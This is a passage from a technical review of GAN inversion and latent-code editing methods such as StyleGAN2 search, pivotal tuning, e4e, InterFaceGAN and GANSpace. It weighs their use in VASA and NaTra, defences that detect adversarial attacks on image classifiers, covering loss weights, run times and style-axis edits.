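Each bracket measures how closely the map resembles itself after a shift of one pixel. The result is close to 0 for true noise, where neighbouring values are unrelated, and closer to 1 for a picture, where they are usually alike. A one-pixel shift reveals only fine structure, so the program repeats the test on smaller versions of the map, averaging 2 × 2 blocks until the map is 8 × 8. It doubles the values each time, because averaging four independent numbers halves their spread. After every optimization step, it resets each map to mean 0 and variance 1.

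The weights that Wang and colleagues print for VASA do not match those of StyleGAN2, the method they follow. They set $\lambda_P = \lambda_M = \alpha = 10^5$. StyleGAN2 uses a weight of 1 for LPIPS and $10^5$ for the noise penalty, and has no squared-error term. Scaling the whole loss by a constant does not move its minimum, so VASA's weights as printed are equivalent to 1, 1 and 1. Relative to LPIPS, its noise penalty is 100,000 times weaker than in StyleGAN2.

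A noise map with a correlation of 0.01 between neighbours in one direction has a penalty of 0.0001. StyleGAN2 multiplies this by $10^5$, giving 10, far above the LPIPS distances of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 that are usual for reconstructed faces. With equal weights, the penalty stays at 0.0001, which is too small to have much effect on the search. Perhaps only $\alpha$ was meant to be $10^5$. If the printed values are right, almost nothing stops the search from storing the photograph in the noise.

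VASA's results fit the weaker penalty slightly better, since Wang and colleagues report that the fitted noise recovers freckles, facial muscle lines and hairlines. With StyleGAN2's penalty weights, the noise maps should carry little information about the particular photograph. Roich, Mokady and colleagues note in *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021) that the maps then play only a minor role in the final image.

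The squared error raises a similar doubt. As printed, it is a sum over all the colour values, so an average squared error of 0.01 per value would add up to about 31,000 for a full-size face, and LPIPS would hardly affect the total. Wang and colleagues define a symbol $N$ next to the formula but never use it, so the formula may be missing a division by $N$.

The noise maps can also store an adversarial perturbation. VASA reuses the fitted maps to generate the edited copies, so the perturbation would reappear in all of them. Even a strong penalty offers limited protection, because it blocks smooth structure, and a perturbation whose neighbouring values are unrelated looks like legitimate noise.

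### Staying close to the encoder's estimate

Nothing in VASA's loss keeps the code near its starting point. Chai and colleagues add a term that does. With their average pixel difference written as $\ell_1$, they minimise

$$\ell_1\big(G(w),x\big) + \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(G(w),x\big) + 0.5\,\big\|w-E(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

The last term had weight 1 when they trained the encoder, because they knew the true code of each generated image. For a photograph, the encoder only estimates the code, so they halve the weight. The term matters more for them than it would for VASA, because they search in the more flexible space W+.

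The extra term could help against an attack because it limits how far the search can move the code to reproduce a perturbation. But if the attacker has misled the encoder, as happened with the cloaked portraits, the term also keeps the code near the wrong face.

Chai and colleagues use L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent gradients and so can choose better steps than plain gradient descent. They run 500 iterations, which take 30 to 45 seconds per image on a V100 GPU, depending on the generator's resolution. Processing 10,000 images, the number on which Wang and colleagues tested their detector, would take 83 to 125 GPU-hours. A laboratory with eight of these GPUs could finish overnight, but a service that checks each photograph as it arrives would make every user wait at least half a minute.

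### Adjusting the generator to a data set

Generator fine-tuning changes the network's weights and leaves the codes unchanged. In NaTra, Wang and colleagues freeze the trained encoder and update the generator's weights on images from the target data set, using the same loss that they used to train the encoder to reconstruct real photographs. This is useful when a generator trained on one collection of faces must reproduce another with different lighting or cameras. Fine-tuning happens once per data set, and afterwards each image needs only a pass through the encoder and the generator.

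The adjusted generator is still a compromise over many images, so it can miss the details of a single face, just as the encoder does. Too much adjustment may also make reconstructions worse. Roich and colleagues blame it for the poor reconstructions of ALAE, on which VASA builds. NaTra changes the generator's weights only slightly. Its experiments include versions without two of its other components but none without generator fine-tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

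### Pivotal tuning for a single image

Roich and colleagues adjust the generator to one photograph at a time. They compare this to throwing a dart and then moving the board to make up for a near miss. The first stage is an ordinary search in W for 450 steps, using the StyleGAN2 method. It gives a code $w_p$, the *pivot*, whose image resembles the photograph but often shows a slightly different person. The second stage freezes the pivot and updates the generator's weights for 350 steps:

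$$\min_{\theta^*}\; \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(x, G(w_p;\theta^*)\big) + \big\|x-G(w_p;\theta^*)\big\|_2^2.$$

Pivotal tuning uses a code in W because W codes respond best to edits. A code in W+ matches a photograph more closely but changes less under the same edit. One pose edit turned the head about 15 degrees with a W code and 11 degrees with a W+ code. After pivotal tuning, the same edit still turned the head 14.9 degrees.

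The next table gives their results on 1,000 faces from CelebA-HQ, with times on an RTX 2080, a consumer GPU from 2018. The last column shows those times multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | LPIPS (lower is better) | Identity similarity (higher is better) | Identity after a 10-degree turn | Time per image | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e4e encoder | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.72 | under 1 second | under 3 GPU-hours |
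| Search in W | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.75 | about 1 minute | about 167 GPU-hours |
| Search in W+ | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 4.5 minutes | 750 GPU-hours |
| Pivotal tuning | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.78 | under 3 minutes | under 500 GPU-hours |

Pivotal tuning gives by far the best reconstruction and takes less time than the search in W+. However, its lead in preserving identity nearly disappears after an edit. After a 10-degree turn of the head, the identity similarity is 0.78 for pivotal tuning and 0.77 for W+. These scores are more relevant to a defence than the reconstruction scores because a defence classifies edited copies. A slight smile may change the face less than a turn of the head and preserve more of the lead.

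VASA also searches in W, and its encoder alone gives poor likenesses. If its fine-tuning performed like the W search in the table, the result would still differ substantially from the original face, unless the noise maps corrected the difference.

Roich and colleagues got substantially more distorted images when they used the average code or a random one as the pivot. Updating the code along with the weights hardly changed the results, so they keep it fixed to save computation.

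Changing the weights for one face also affects others. Roich and colleagues call this a *ripple effect*: images from distant codes lose quality, especially after tuning to many people at once. To contain it, they draw a random code $w_z$ and take a step from the pivot towards it,

$$w_r = w_p + 30\,\frac{w_z-w_p}{\|w_z-w_p\|_2},$$

and then penalise any difference between the images that the old and new generators make from $w_r$. The penalty greatly reduces the damage and roughly doubles the time for the second stage. A defence that discards the tuned generator after each image has little need of it, as long as the edited copies stay close to the pivot.

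For a defence, the bigger risk is that pivotal tuning could reproduce the perturbation along with the rest of the image. The defence relies on the generator being unable to do this, but pivotal tuning trains the generator on the attacked image itself. Tuning lets the generator reproduce face paint and hands in front of the face, which it could not make before. It could also learn the perturbation and reproduce it in the edited copies. NaTra is less exposed to this risk because it adjusts the generator to a data set that the defender collected in advance.

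### How long does it take to make 200 copies?

Wang and colleagues report that VASA can produce 200 edited copies of a face in about 0.12 seconds, enough to detect at least 90% of attacked images. They measured this on a laptop with an 8 GB GPU, using 224 × 224 pixel faces. Their classifier takes 0.026 seconds per image, and they conclude that the extra delay is acceptable in practice.

The paper does not state whether the 0.12 seconds includes the 700 fine-tuning steps. Its description of this time mentions only the copies' forward pass through the generator, not the encoder or the search, which every image must go through before any copies can be made.

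The 0.12 seconds for 200 copies is very unlikely to include the search. That time allows 0.6 milliseconds per copy, but only 0.17 milliseconds per step if it had to cover 700 search steps. Each step takes more work than a copy, because the program generates an image, passes it through the LPIPS network and computes gradients back through both networks. The steps must also run one after another, whereas a GPU can make many copies in parallel.

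At Roich and colleagues' pace of 450 steps a minute, 700 steps would take roughly 93 seconds for a full-size face, nearly 800 times the published delay. Smaller faces need less computation, so the factor would be lower at 224 × 224, but the search would still take up nearly all of the time. At 93 seconds each, the 10,000 test images would take about 260 GPU-hours.

Wang and colleagues estimate that preparing one attacked image for adversarial training takes as long as preparing 200 edited copies. If that estimate also leaves out the search, the time saved is much smaller and depends on how many copies share one search. The search runs once per photograph, so 1,000 copies take hardly longer to prepare than 200.

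### Inversion in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still trade speed against accuracy, though less than before. In their 2025 survey, Chen and colleagues observe that researchers have lost interest in searching for each image's code, partly because it is slow. They see the field moving towards methods that combine encoders with search.

In *MambaStyle*, Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues (2025) try to get a closer match from a single pass. Their encoder produces a W+ code and a feature map, and they add the map to the generator's features at the ninth layer. The map preserves the positions of small details but is hard to edit, so a second module adapts it to each change of expression or age. They report that their method balances accuracy, editing quality and speed better than earlier encoders.

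*WarpGAN* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a 3D GAN, which can show the same face from several viewpoints. The method estimates a depth map from the recovered code, uses it to move the photograph's pixels to a new viewpoint, and fills in the hidden parts with another network. It outperformed several leading alternatives.

Both methods gain accuracy by sending information around the small latent code. This helps photo editing but is a drawback for a defence, which relies on the code being too small to carry a perturbation. WarpGAN reuses the original pixels, so an attacker's changes could end up in the edited copy.

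Where accuracy matters most, researchers still tune the generator. *From Blurry to Believable* (2026) reconstructs 3D heads by finding a code and then slightly adjusting the generator. *Condition Matters in Full-head 3D GANs* (2026) uses pivotal tuning for single photographs but reports that the method needs an accurate estimate of the head's pose, which is often unavailable for profile and back views. Newer GPUs will have shortened the times in the table, but the hundreds of steps must still run one after another.

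*Advancing Facial Stylization through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision* (2025) uses a fast encoder for faces that need an immediate result and a slower search to find the codes of reference images, which it stores and reuses. The same approach works when training a classifier on edited copies, because the training images are known in advance. A detector cannot compute codes ahead of time because every photograph it receives is new.

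A closer match may not be the right goal for a detector. In *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection*, Wijayasiri, Bacarreza and colleagues (2026) point out that better reconstruction does not by itself show that detection is better. They look for malware by turning program files into images and encoding them as seven style vectors. They then move the vectors in small steps towards the region that harmless files occupy, and use the number of steps needed as a sign of malware. VASA's search instead moves the code towards the input, whether or not someone has tampered with it.

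## What the reconstructed image loses

Even after hundreds of search steps, a reconstruction differs from the photograph. The generator may be unable to produce the photograph from any code, or the search may miss a good code that exists. The two pictures may also look alike to a person while the classifier reacts to faint traces that the generator leaves in its images.

The inversion loss covers only the generator and the search. If $w^*$ is the recovered code, then

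$$\mathcal{L}(G(w^*),x) = \min_w \mathcal{L}(G(w),x) + \Big[\mathcal{L}(G(w^*),x) - \min_w \mathcal{L}(G(w),x)\Big].$$

A reconstructed image can differ from the original for two reasons: the generator may be unable to produce the original exactly, and the search may miss the closest image the generator can produce. The reconstruction loss measures this mismatch without using the classifier, so a small loss does not guarantee that the classifier will give both images the same label.

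Nobody knows how closely the generator can match a real photograph, but some comparisons help show whether a mismatch comes from the generator or from the search for a code. An image that the generator made has a code that reproduces it exactly, so any mismatch must come from the search. If adjusting the generator's weights greatly improves a match, as it does in pivotal tuning, the unadjusted generator was probably the main obstacle.

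An encoder can fail on unusual faces. *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning* (2026) edits photographs of patients to predict the effect of injections. Its encoder, trained mostly on healthy people, reconstructs severely asymmetric faces poorly, so the method refines the code with 30 steps of search that give extra weight to the eyes and mouth. The refined code preserves the patient's identity, which suggests that the generator could produce such faces but the encoder had failed to find their codes.

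### What StyleGAN2 cannot recover

Chai and colleagues ranked their test photographs by the LPIPS distance between each one and its reconstruction. The best matches had standard poses and plain backgrounds. Among faces, the worst matches were pictures with text, large headgear or objects other than the face. Among cars and cats, the worst matches had detailed textures, ornate backgrounds or unusual poses.

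Some of these failures come from the generator's training data. The cat generator was trained on about 1.7 million pictures and is biased towards cat faces. Chai and colleagues got a worse reconstruction when they centred a photograph on the cat's whole body than when they centred it on the face, so they used a landmark detector to align every cat's face before inversion.

Lost detail matters to a classifier only if the label depends on it. A smile classifier, for example, was as accurate on reconstructions made with 250 steps of search as on the original photographs, at 93.6%. Another 250 steps reduced the LPIPS distance between the two from 0.179 to 0.152, but accuracy fell slightly, to 93.4%.

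Car models are much harder to reproduce. Chai and colleagues used a collection of 16,185 photographs labelled by make, model and year, with 196 classes. StyleGAN2 could not reproduce the details that distinguish one model from another, despite training on 5.5 million pictures of cars. Chai and colleagues therefore kept 4,063 of the photographs and sorted them into three body types: SUV, sedan and cab (a pickup truck). A defence for a classifier of car models could not simplify the task this way. The classifier would often mislabel the copies of clean photographs, and a detector would treat the disagreement with the original's label as a sign of attack.

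### Why varied images are harder

On CIFAR-10, the classifier that Chai and colleagues trained correctly labels 95.04% of the test photographs but only 84.68% of their StyleGAN2 reconstructions, so its error rate triples from about 5% to 15%. Reconstruction therefore changes the label of at least one picture in ten before any attack or edit. The loss of about 10 percentage points is much smaller than the 29 points lost with InvGAN, the earlier defence by Lin and colleagues, but it is still large for a defence.

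The search also started from a predicted class, which an attack could change. Chai and colleagues used a class-conditional generator, which takes a class label as well as a random vector, because the unconditional version gave poorer reconstructions. For each photograph, they predicted the class, started the search from the average code for that class, and ran it for 200 steps, which took about eight seconds. A classifier with 95% accuracy on clean photographs nearly always gives the right starting point for them, but after a successful attack the search would start from the wrong class and might settle on an image of the class the attacker chose.

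Chai and colleagues report that on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, inverting the images substantially reduced performance, and that edited copies therefore offered little benefit. They give no accuracy figure for this dataset.

Aligned faces are easier for a generator because the eyes and mouth are always in nearly the same place, so it only has to learn how faces vary within that layout. CIFAR-10 mixes frogs, ships and trucks, and in ImageNet photographs the subjects also appear at many positions and sizes. A generator for either dataset has to divide its capacity among very different kinds of picture.

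Some single categories are hard to reconstruct for the same reason. In *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation*, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) observe that pictures of horses have no common structure and fall into many distinct types. Their closest-matching encoder gave an average LPIPS distance of 0.17 for faces, 0.36 for horses and 0.41 for cats.

*Recall* roughly measures how much of a collection a generator covers. It is the share of real images that lie close to some generated image, as judged by the features of a trained vision network. *StyleGAN-XL* (2022) reports a recall of 0.28 at 256 × 256 pixels for BigGAN, an older ImageNet generator. By this measure, most ImageNet photographs have no close counterpart among BigGAN's images, so a better search could do little to improve their reconstructions.

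### A closer match can make edits worse

Tov and colleagues describe a distortion–editability trade-off. Codes that reduce distortion, the difference between a reconstruction and its original, often have lower editability, meaning they respond worse to edits.

The tradeoff between matching the photograph and editing it cleanly arises because StyleGAN trains mostly on codes in W. A search in W+ can reach codes that the mapping network would never produce, and the generator never learned to make good images from them. A direction that adds a clean smile to an ordinary code may warp the face when added to one of these codes. *The Devil is in the Details* (2024) gives the related explanation that a code with fewer numbers matches the photograph less well, but its small size helps keep it among the codes that the generator handles well.

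Tov and colleagues designed their encoder, e4e, to stay near W. It estimates one vector for the whole image and a small offset for each later layer:

$$E(x) = (w,\; w+\Delta_1,\; \ldots,\; w+\Delta_{17}).$$

For the first 20,000 training steps, the offsets are all zero. Training then lets one more offset vary every 2,000 steps, starting with the coarse layers. A penalty, $\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|_2$, keeps the offsets small. A second network learns to distinguish the encoder's vectors from the mapping network's, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.

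The table compares e4e with the same encoder trained without these restrictions. For faces, the unrestricted version is equivalent to pSp, the W+ encoder by Richardson and colleagues.

| Measurement | Unrestricted encoder | e4e |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the vectors across layers, faces | 324.76 | 20.18 |
| Distance from the true code, generated faces | 364.51 | 57.67 |
| Distance from the true code, generated cars | 316.14 | 39.85 |
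| LPIPS, faces (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS, cars | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS, horses | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Preferred after an edit, faces | 14.33% | 85.67% |
| Preferred after an edit, cars | 18.33% | 81.67% |
| Preferred after an edit, horses | 13.50% | 86.50% |
| Error after adding a smile and undoing it | 48.08 | 19.92 |

On faces and horses, e4e matches the photograph less closely but gives edits that people strongly prefer. On cars, it improves the edits without worsening LPIPS, so the trade-off is less severe for some kinds of image.

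The distances from the true code come from 5,000 generated images whose codes were known. The unrestricted encoder matches real photographs more closely, but the codes it returned for these images were far from the true ones. The cats that a face generator could reproduce also showed that an image can match closely without its code being right.

The last row measures what Tov and colleagues call *latent editing consistency*. They encode a photograph, edit the code, generate an image from it, encode that image and reverse the edit in the new code. The score is the distance between the first code and the last. It does not measure how closely the generated image resembles the photograph. An encoder that returned the same code for every picture would be useless, but its error would be no larger than the edit.

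The preferences come from 87 people, who chose the more realistic of two images. Tov and colleagues relied on human judgement because two automatic measures of realism often contradicted each other. However, a defence needs the edited copy to show the same person, and a realistic face may belong to someone else. In tests by Roich and colleagues, e4e preserved identity least well of the four methods, so its edits may look better but be less useful for face recognition.

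Another result supports using e4e as a defence. Tov and colleagues tested a photograph with a patch crudely pasted into it. A search in W+ reproduced the edited photograph closely, while e4e returned a more realistic image that matched it less well. An adversarial perturbation is much fainter than a pasted patch, but the example illustrates how a search for a close match can preserve tampering that a restricted encoder removes.

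### The domain gap between photographs and reconstructions

A classifier trained on photographs tends to be less accurate on reconstructions. Some of the loss occurs because the reconstruction omits something the label depends on. Some may also come from the *domain gap*, the systematic difference between photographs and generated images. Chai and colleagues cite several studies in which programs reliably detected generated images by their artefacts. A classifier can respond to such artefacts even when they are irrelevant to its task.

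One remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on reconstructions with the labels of their originals:

$$\min_C \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}\big(C(G(w^*)),\, y\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification error. For cars and cats, Chai and colleagues started with a classifier trained on photographs and kept training it at a very low learning rate. Each batch had an equal chance of containing photographs or generated images. In some runs they replaced the plain reconstructions with edited copies.

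The next table gives the resulting accuracies. Where the test includes copies, the final label comes from a weighted average over photographs and copies.

| Classifier | Test images | Cars | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | One crop of the photograph | 95.8% | 92.3% |
| Trained on photographs | Several random crops | 96.6% | about the same as one crop |
| Trained on photographs | Photographs and copies | 96.9% | no improvement |
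| Fine-tuned on generated images | Photographs only | not stated | 93.2% |
| Fine-tuned on generated images | Photographs and copies | 97.9% | 93.3% |

The gains are small. Accuracy rises from 96.9% to 97.9% on the car test, or about ten of 1,049 photographs, and from 92.3% to 93.2% on the cat test, or about five of 600. With so few test images, the standard error of a single accuracy is about half a percentage point for cars and one point for cats. Chai and colleagues' error bars reflect the random choice of copies and leave out this uncertainty from the small number of test photographs.

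The cat result also suggests that fine-tuning does more than close the domain gap. Nearly all of the improvement appears when the classifier labels ordinary photographs, where there is no gap. The generated images probably helped as extra training data for a task with only 1,200 training photographs. Simpler sources of variety can help as much. A car classifier that Chai and colleagues trained on photographs rotated by up to 10 degrees slightly outperformed every version that used generated images.

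Fine-tuning also helps distinguish the domain gap from lost content. If artefacts were the only problem, a classifier that had learned to ignore them should recover most of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, fine-tuning on reconstructions lowered the classifier's overall accuracy, and Chai and colleagues conclude that the reconstructions do not preserve the true class well enough.

This remedy has a further drawback for a defence, because the owner must now retrain the classifier for a particular generator.

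### Newer generators and inversion methods

Newer GANs can generate varied images well, but inversion has improved less. StyleGAN-XL extended the StyleGAN design to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and raised recall at 256 × 256 pixels to 0.53. The paper reports inverting 5,000 ImageNet photographs at 512 × 512 with 1,000 steps of search in W, which gave a mean squared error of 0.06, against 0.10 for BigGAN. The typical error is therefore about a quarter of the full brightness range, some 15 times the usual attack budget on ImageNet, so the reconstruction changes the photograph far more than the attack does. The paper does not report how many reconstructions a classifier still labels correctly.

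The reconstructions also score worse than the generator's ordinary output. The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) compares two collections of images using features from a trained network, and lower values are better. StyleGAN-XL scores 2.41 for new images and 21.73 for reconstructions. The smaller number of reconstructions raises their FID somewhat, but is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

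Pivotal tuning let StyleGAN-XL reproduce pictures almost exactly, even ones unlike those in ImageNet, but with the same risk of copying an attacker's perturbation. Its designers found StyleGAN-XL noticeably harder to edit than StyleGAN2, and style mixing worked best on pictures with aligned subjects. The search also starts from classes that a classifier suggests, so a successful attack could mislead the search in the same way as on CIFAR-10.

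More recent GANs use transformers. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, trained one on ImageNet with an FID of 2.18 and a recall of 0.572 at 256 × 256. Their generator still makes each image in a single pass from a small code, and moving between codes blends the images smoothly. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) also finds that transformer-based GANs can be competitive at one-step generation. Both results make the generator less likely to be the obstacle, but even when a generator makes good new images, a search may fail to find the code for a given photograph, as the scores for StyleGAN-XL illustrate.

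Work on inversion still concentrates on one category of image at a time. Lopez and colleagues trained and tested their 2025 encoder on faces and cars, with a separate generator for each. In a 2025 survey, Chen and colleagues list the conflict between close reconstruction and controllable editing as an open problem for both GANs and diffusion models. They also report that existing methods carry over poorly from one kind of image to another, such as from medical scans to ordinary photographs.

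## Editing the code: style axes and style mixing

Once the defence has a code $w^*$ for the photograph, it changes the code and generates the picture again. The simplest change is a step along a style axis:

$$\hat{w} = w^* + \gamma a.$$

The axis $a$ has as many numbers as the code. The sign of the strength $\gamma$ sets the direction of the edit, so if a positive value adds a smile, a negative value removes one.

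It is hard to find an axis that changes the smile and little else. StyleGAN learns from unlabelled photographs, so its training doesn't identify any axis as "smiling". Researchers find the axis after training, either from labelled faces or from the way the codes vary.

### Finding an axis with labels

For VASA, Wang and colleagues suggest taking labels from a commercial service such as Microsoft's Azure face recognition, which reports expression, head angle, glasses and other attributes. They invert the labelled photographs to get their codes and offer two ways to compute the axis.

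One way averages differences between pairs of faces. If faces $p$ and $q$ have codes $w^*_p$ and $w^*_q$ and smile labels $s_p$ and $s_q$, then

$$a \approx \text{average over pairs of } \frac{w^*_p - w^*_q}{s_p - s_q}.$$

A single pair is nearly useless because the two people also differ in age, hair and lighting. Over many pairs, those differences should mostly cancel, leaving the change in code that accompanies one unit of smile. A careful implementation would skip pairs with almost equal labels, because dividing by a label difference of 0.01 multiplies every unrelated difference between the two faces by 100.

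The other way turns the labels into two groups, with 0 for faces below the median and 1 for faces above it, and fits a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{smiling} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a \cdot w + c)}}.$$

The probability is one half wherever $a \cdot w + c = 0$. The codes that satisfy this equation form a flat boundary with smiling faces on one side. The vector $a$ is perpendicular to the boundary (its *normal vector*), so moving along it is the shortest way across, and VASA uses it as the style axis.

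The two methods can produce different axes. Suppose one coordinate of the code controls smiling, another controls gender, and the women in the photographs smile more often than the men. Smiling faces then differ from the others in both coordinates, so the averaged differences point partly towards gender. Logistic regression can predict the smile from the first coordinate alone, so its axis can leave gender out. In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that smiling and gender are correlated in FFHQ, though not in CelebA-HQ.

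InterFaceGAN also looks for a flat boundary, but starts from generated faces. It draws 500,000 random codes, generates a face from each, and uses a trained network to score the faces for smiling, age, gender, eyeglasses and pose. For each attribute, it keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring codes. It then fits a linear support vector machine, another method for finding a flat boundary, to 70% of these codes and checks the result on the rest.

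Dropping the middle of the range removes faces that the scoring network cannot judge reliably, such as middle-aged people when the attribute is age. VASA's median split keeps them all, so two nearly identical half-smiles can receive opposite labels. InterFaceGAN also generates each face from a known code, so its codes are exact, while VASA's contain inversion error. Inverting 500,000 photographs at the 93 seconds per face estimated earlier for VASA's search would take about a year and a half on one GPU.

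Flat boundaries work fairly well. With the Progressive GAN, an older face generator, these boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme faces and over 75% of the faces outside the two extreme groups. In StyleGAN, the boundaries separated faces better in W than in the space of $z$.

Shen and colleagues model the attribute score as proportional to the code's distance from the boundary, so equal steps along the axis should have equal effects. This holds only over a limited range. When they moved codes far along the axis, the faces stopped looking like the same person. Fewer than one in a million random codes $z$ lie more than 5 units from any given boundary, so the generator was trained on almost no codes beyond that distance.

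An axis can also be used to generate training data for a faster editor. Shen and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of faces per attribute, before and after the edit, and trained an image-to-image network to turn the first face into the second. This network edits a photograph in one pass without inverting it. It handled gender and eyeglasses better than smiles, which require the lips to move. A defence could save most of its running time this way, but the network would receive the attacked pixels directly, and the perturbation would not have to pass through a small latent code.

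### A worked example

A real code in W has 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let

$$w^* = (1.0,\; 0.5,\; -0.2), \qquad a = (0.6,\; 0.8,\; 0).$$

The axis has length 1, since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$. For $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$ the edited codes are

$$(1.0+0.3,\; 0.5+0.4,\; -0.2) = (1.3,\; 0.9,\; -0.2),$$
$$(1.0-0.3,\; 0.5-0.4,\; -0.2) = (0.7,\; 0.1,\; -0.2).$$

Now suppose that the second coordinate carries the person's identity. Both edits change it, and by more than they change the first coordinate. Shen and colleagues remove such an unwanted part by *projection*. If $n$ is a vector of length 1 along the attribute to protect, the corrected axis is

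$$a' = a - (a \cdot n)\,n.$$

Here $n = (0, 1, 0)$ and $a \cdot n = 0.8$, which gives $a' = (0.6, 0, 0)$. Scaling this back to length 1 gives $(1, 0, 0)$. A shift of $\gamma = 0.5$ now produces $(1.5, 0.5, -0.2)$, which leaves the identity coordinate at 0.5.

As a side effect, the rescaling makes the same $\gamma$ produce a stronger smile, because the new axis moves the first coordinate by 0.5 instead of 0.3. A defender who chose $\gamma$ by looking at the old copies would need to reduce it to 0.3 to get the same smile.

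To protect several attributes at once, the program subtracts the part of $a$ that lies in the space spanned by all their directions. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $N$, this is

$$a' = a - N(N^\top N)^{-1}N^\top a.$$

Each protected direction leaves fewer directions for the edit. Identity depends on a single coordinate in the example, but in practice it probably depends on more, because telling thousands of people apart requires many differences between faces.

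Projection helps less in W than the example suggests. Shen and colleagues found that the axes for their five attributes were already almost perpendicular there, so projection hardly changed them. Yet making a face older still tended to add eyeglasses. If both attributes were exactly linear in the code, a step along one axis could not affect an attribute whose axis is perpendicular to it. The flat boundaries must therefore be an approximation, and they suggest that curved ones might do better. In the space of $z$, where the axes are less perpendicular, projection did separate age from eyeglasses. Wang and colleagues describe no projection step for VASA.

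### Finding axes without labels

Labels limit the defender to attributes that somebody has thought of and can measure. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the variation in the codes themselves. It draws a million random vectors $z$, passes them through the mapping network to get codes in W, and applies *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the codes vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For StyleGAN, this takes about two minutes on a desktop computer and needs no photographs.

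With the components as the columns of a matrix $V$, an edit is

$$\hat{w} = w + Vx,$$

where each entry of $x$ acts like a slider. Moving one slider and leaving the rest at zero gives back the shift formula, with that component as the axis.

PCA orders the components but does not show what each one changes, so a person has to move each slider and look at the result. Härkönen and colleagues found that large changes of shape and viewpoint were confined to roughly the first 20 components in every generator they examined. On faces, the first 100 of the 512 components account for 85% of the variance and nearly all of the overall appearance. The components are also almost statistically independent, so moving one slider does not make the other settings unusual.

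A defender cannot choose PCA components by variance alone, because variance measures how much the codes differ along a direction, not whether the change is harmless. For faces, the largest component mainly changes gender, and the second mixes gender with head rotation. The PCA edits looked similar to edits along axes found from labels but tended to mix attributes slightly more.

Some edits also have little or no effect on certain images. One component adds wrinkles to adult faces but does almost nothing to a child's. Nearly unchanged copies are of little use to a detector, because the classifier is likely to give them the same label as the original.

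The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) presents GANSpace as a way to get more varied generated images and finer control, both of which a defence needs.

Generators without a W space take more work. BigGAN, for example, feeds its random vector $z$ straight into the image layers. This vector has the same spread in every direction, so PCA on it would find nothing. Härkönen and colleagues apply PCA to the feature maps of an early layer instead. They then find the latent direction $u_k$ that best matches component $k$ by least squares:

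$$u_k = \arg\min_u \sum_j \big\| u\,x_j^k - z_j \big\|_2^2,$$

where $x_j^k$ is the position of sample $j$ along the component. The computation takes about an hour and a half. In the classes they tested, one component always zoomed the picture, but later components could change meaning: a bluer image might suggest winter in one class and night in another. A defender of an ImageNet classifier would have to inspect the edits class by class.

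For NaTra, Wang and colleagues follow the GANSpace procedure but replace PCA with UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). UMAP places points from a high-dimensional space on a map with fewer dimensions, keeping neighbours together where possible. The map can bend, so its dimensions do not correspond to straight lines in the original space. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced the method, states that the map's dimensions have no specific meaning and recommends PCA or a similar linear method when interpretation is important.

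NaTra nevertheless gives the edit as $w' = w + Vr$ and describes $V$ as a basis of directions. Unlike PCA, UMAP does not produce such a basis, and Wang and colleagues do not explain how they get $V$ from UMAP's output. They also list the same components and slider ranges as GANSpace, including component 37, which changes the roundness of the face. Two such different algorithms are unlikely to number their components the same way, so the axes may have come from PCA, or the list may describe GANSpace's results. Either way, NaTra gives little evidence about how well UMAP finds style axes.

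### Editing only some layers

An axis that mixes two attributes can sometimes be cleaned up by using it at only some layers. With $w^*_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$, the edited code is

$$\hat{w}_l = \begin{cases} w^*_l + \gamma a & \text{at the chosen layers,} \\ w^*_l & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

Härkönen and colleagues applied their second face component, which mixes rotation and gender, to the first three layers only. This still turned the head but changed gender and identity less. Another component changed lighting, age and hairstyle together. When they applied it to all but the first five layers, it changed mainly the lighting.

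Shen and colleagues measured where each attribute responds. They shifted codes along an axis at one group of StyleGAN layers at a time and recorded the average rise in the attribute's score:

| Layers edited | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 1–2 (4 × 4) | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 3–4 (8 × 8) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
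| 5–6 (16 × 16) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 7–8 (32 × 32) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 9–18 (64 × 64 and up) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The smile responds most to edits at layers 3 and 4, which belong to the coarse group. This measurement only partly supports Wang and colleagues, who place facial expression in the middle layers. The effects of editing each group separately add up to more than the effect of editing all layers at once (0.67 against 0.50 for the smile), so their effects partly overlap.

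VASA has a single vector for the whole face, and shifting it affects every layer. Restricting a smile edit to layers 3–6 should keep most of the effect while leaving the layers for pose and colour unchanged. The edit could still alter gender, which responds almost entirely to changes in layers 3 and 4.

### How far to shift

Wang and colleagues set the size of the shift from the spread of the style in their labelled data, $\sigma_{\text{style}}$. For each copy VASA draws a new value of $\gamma$ from the range

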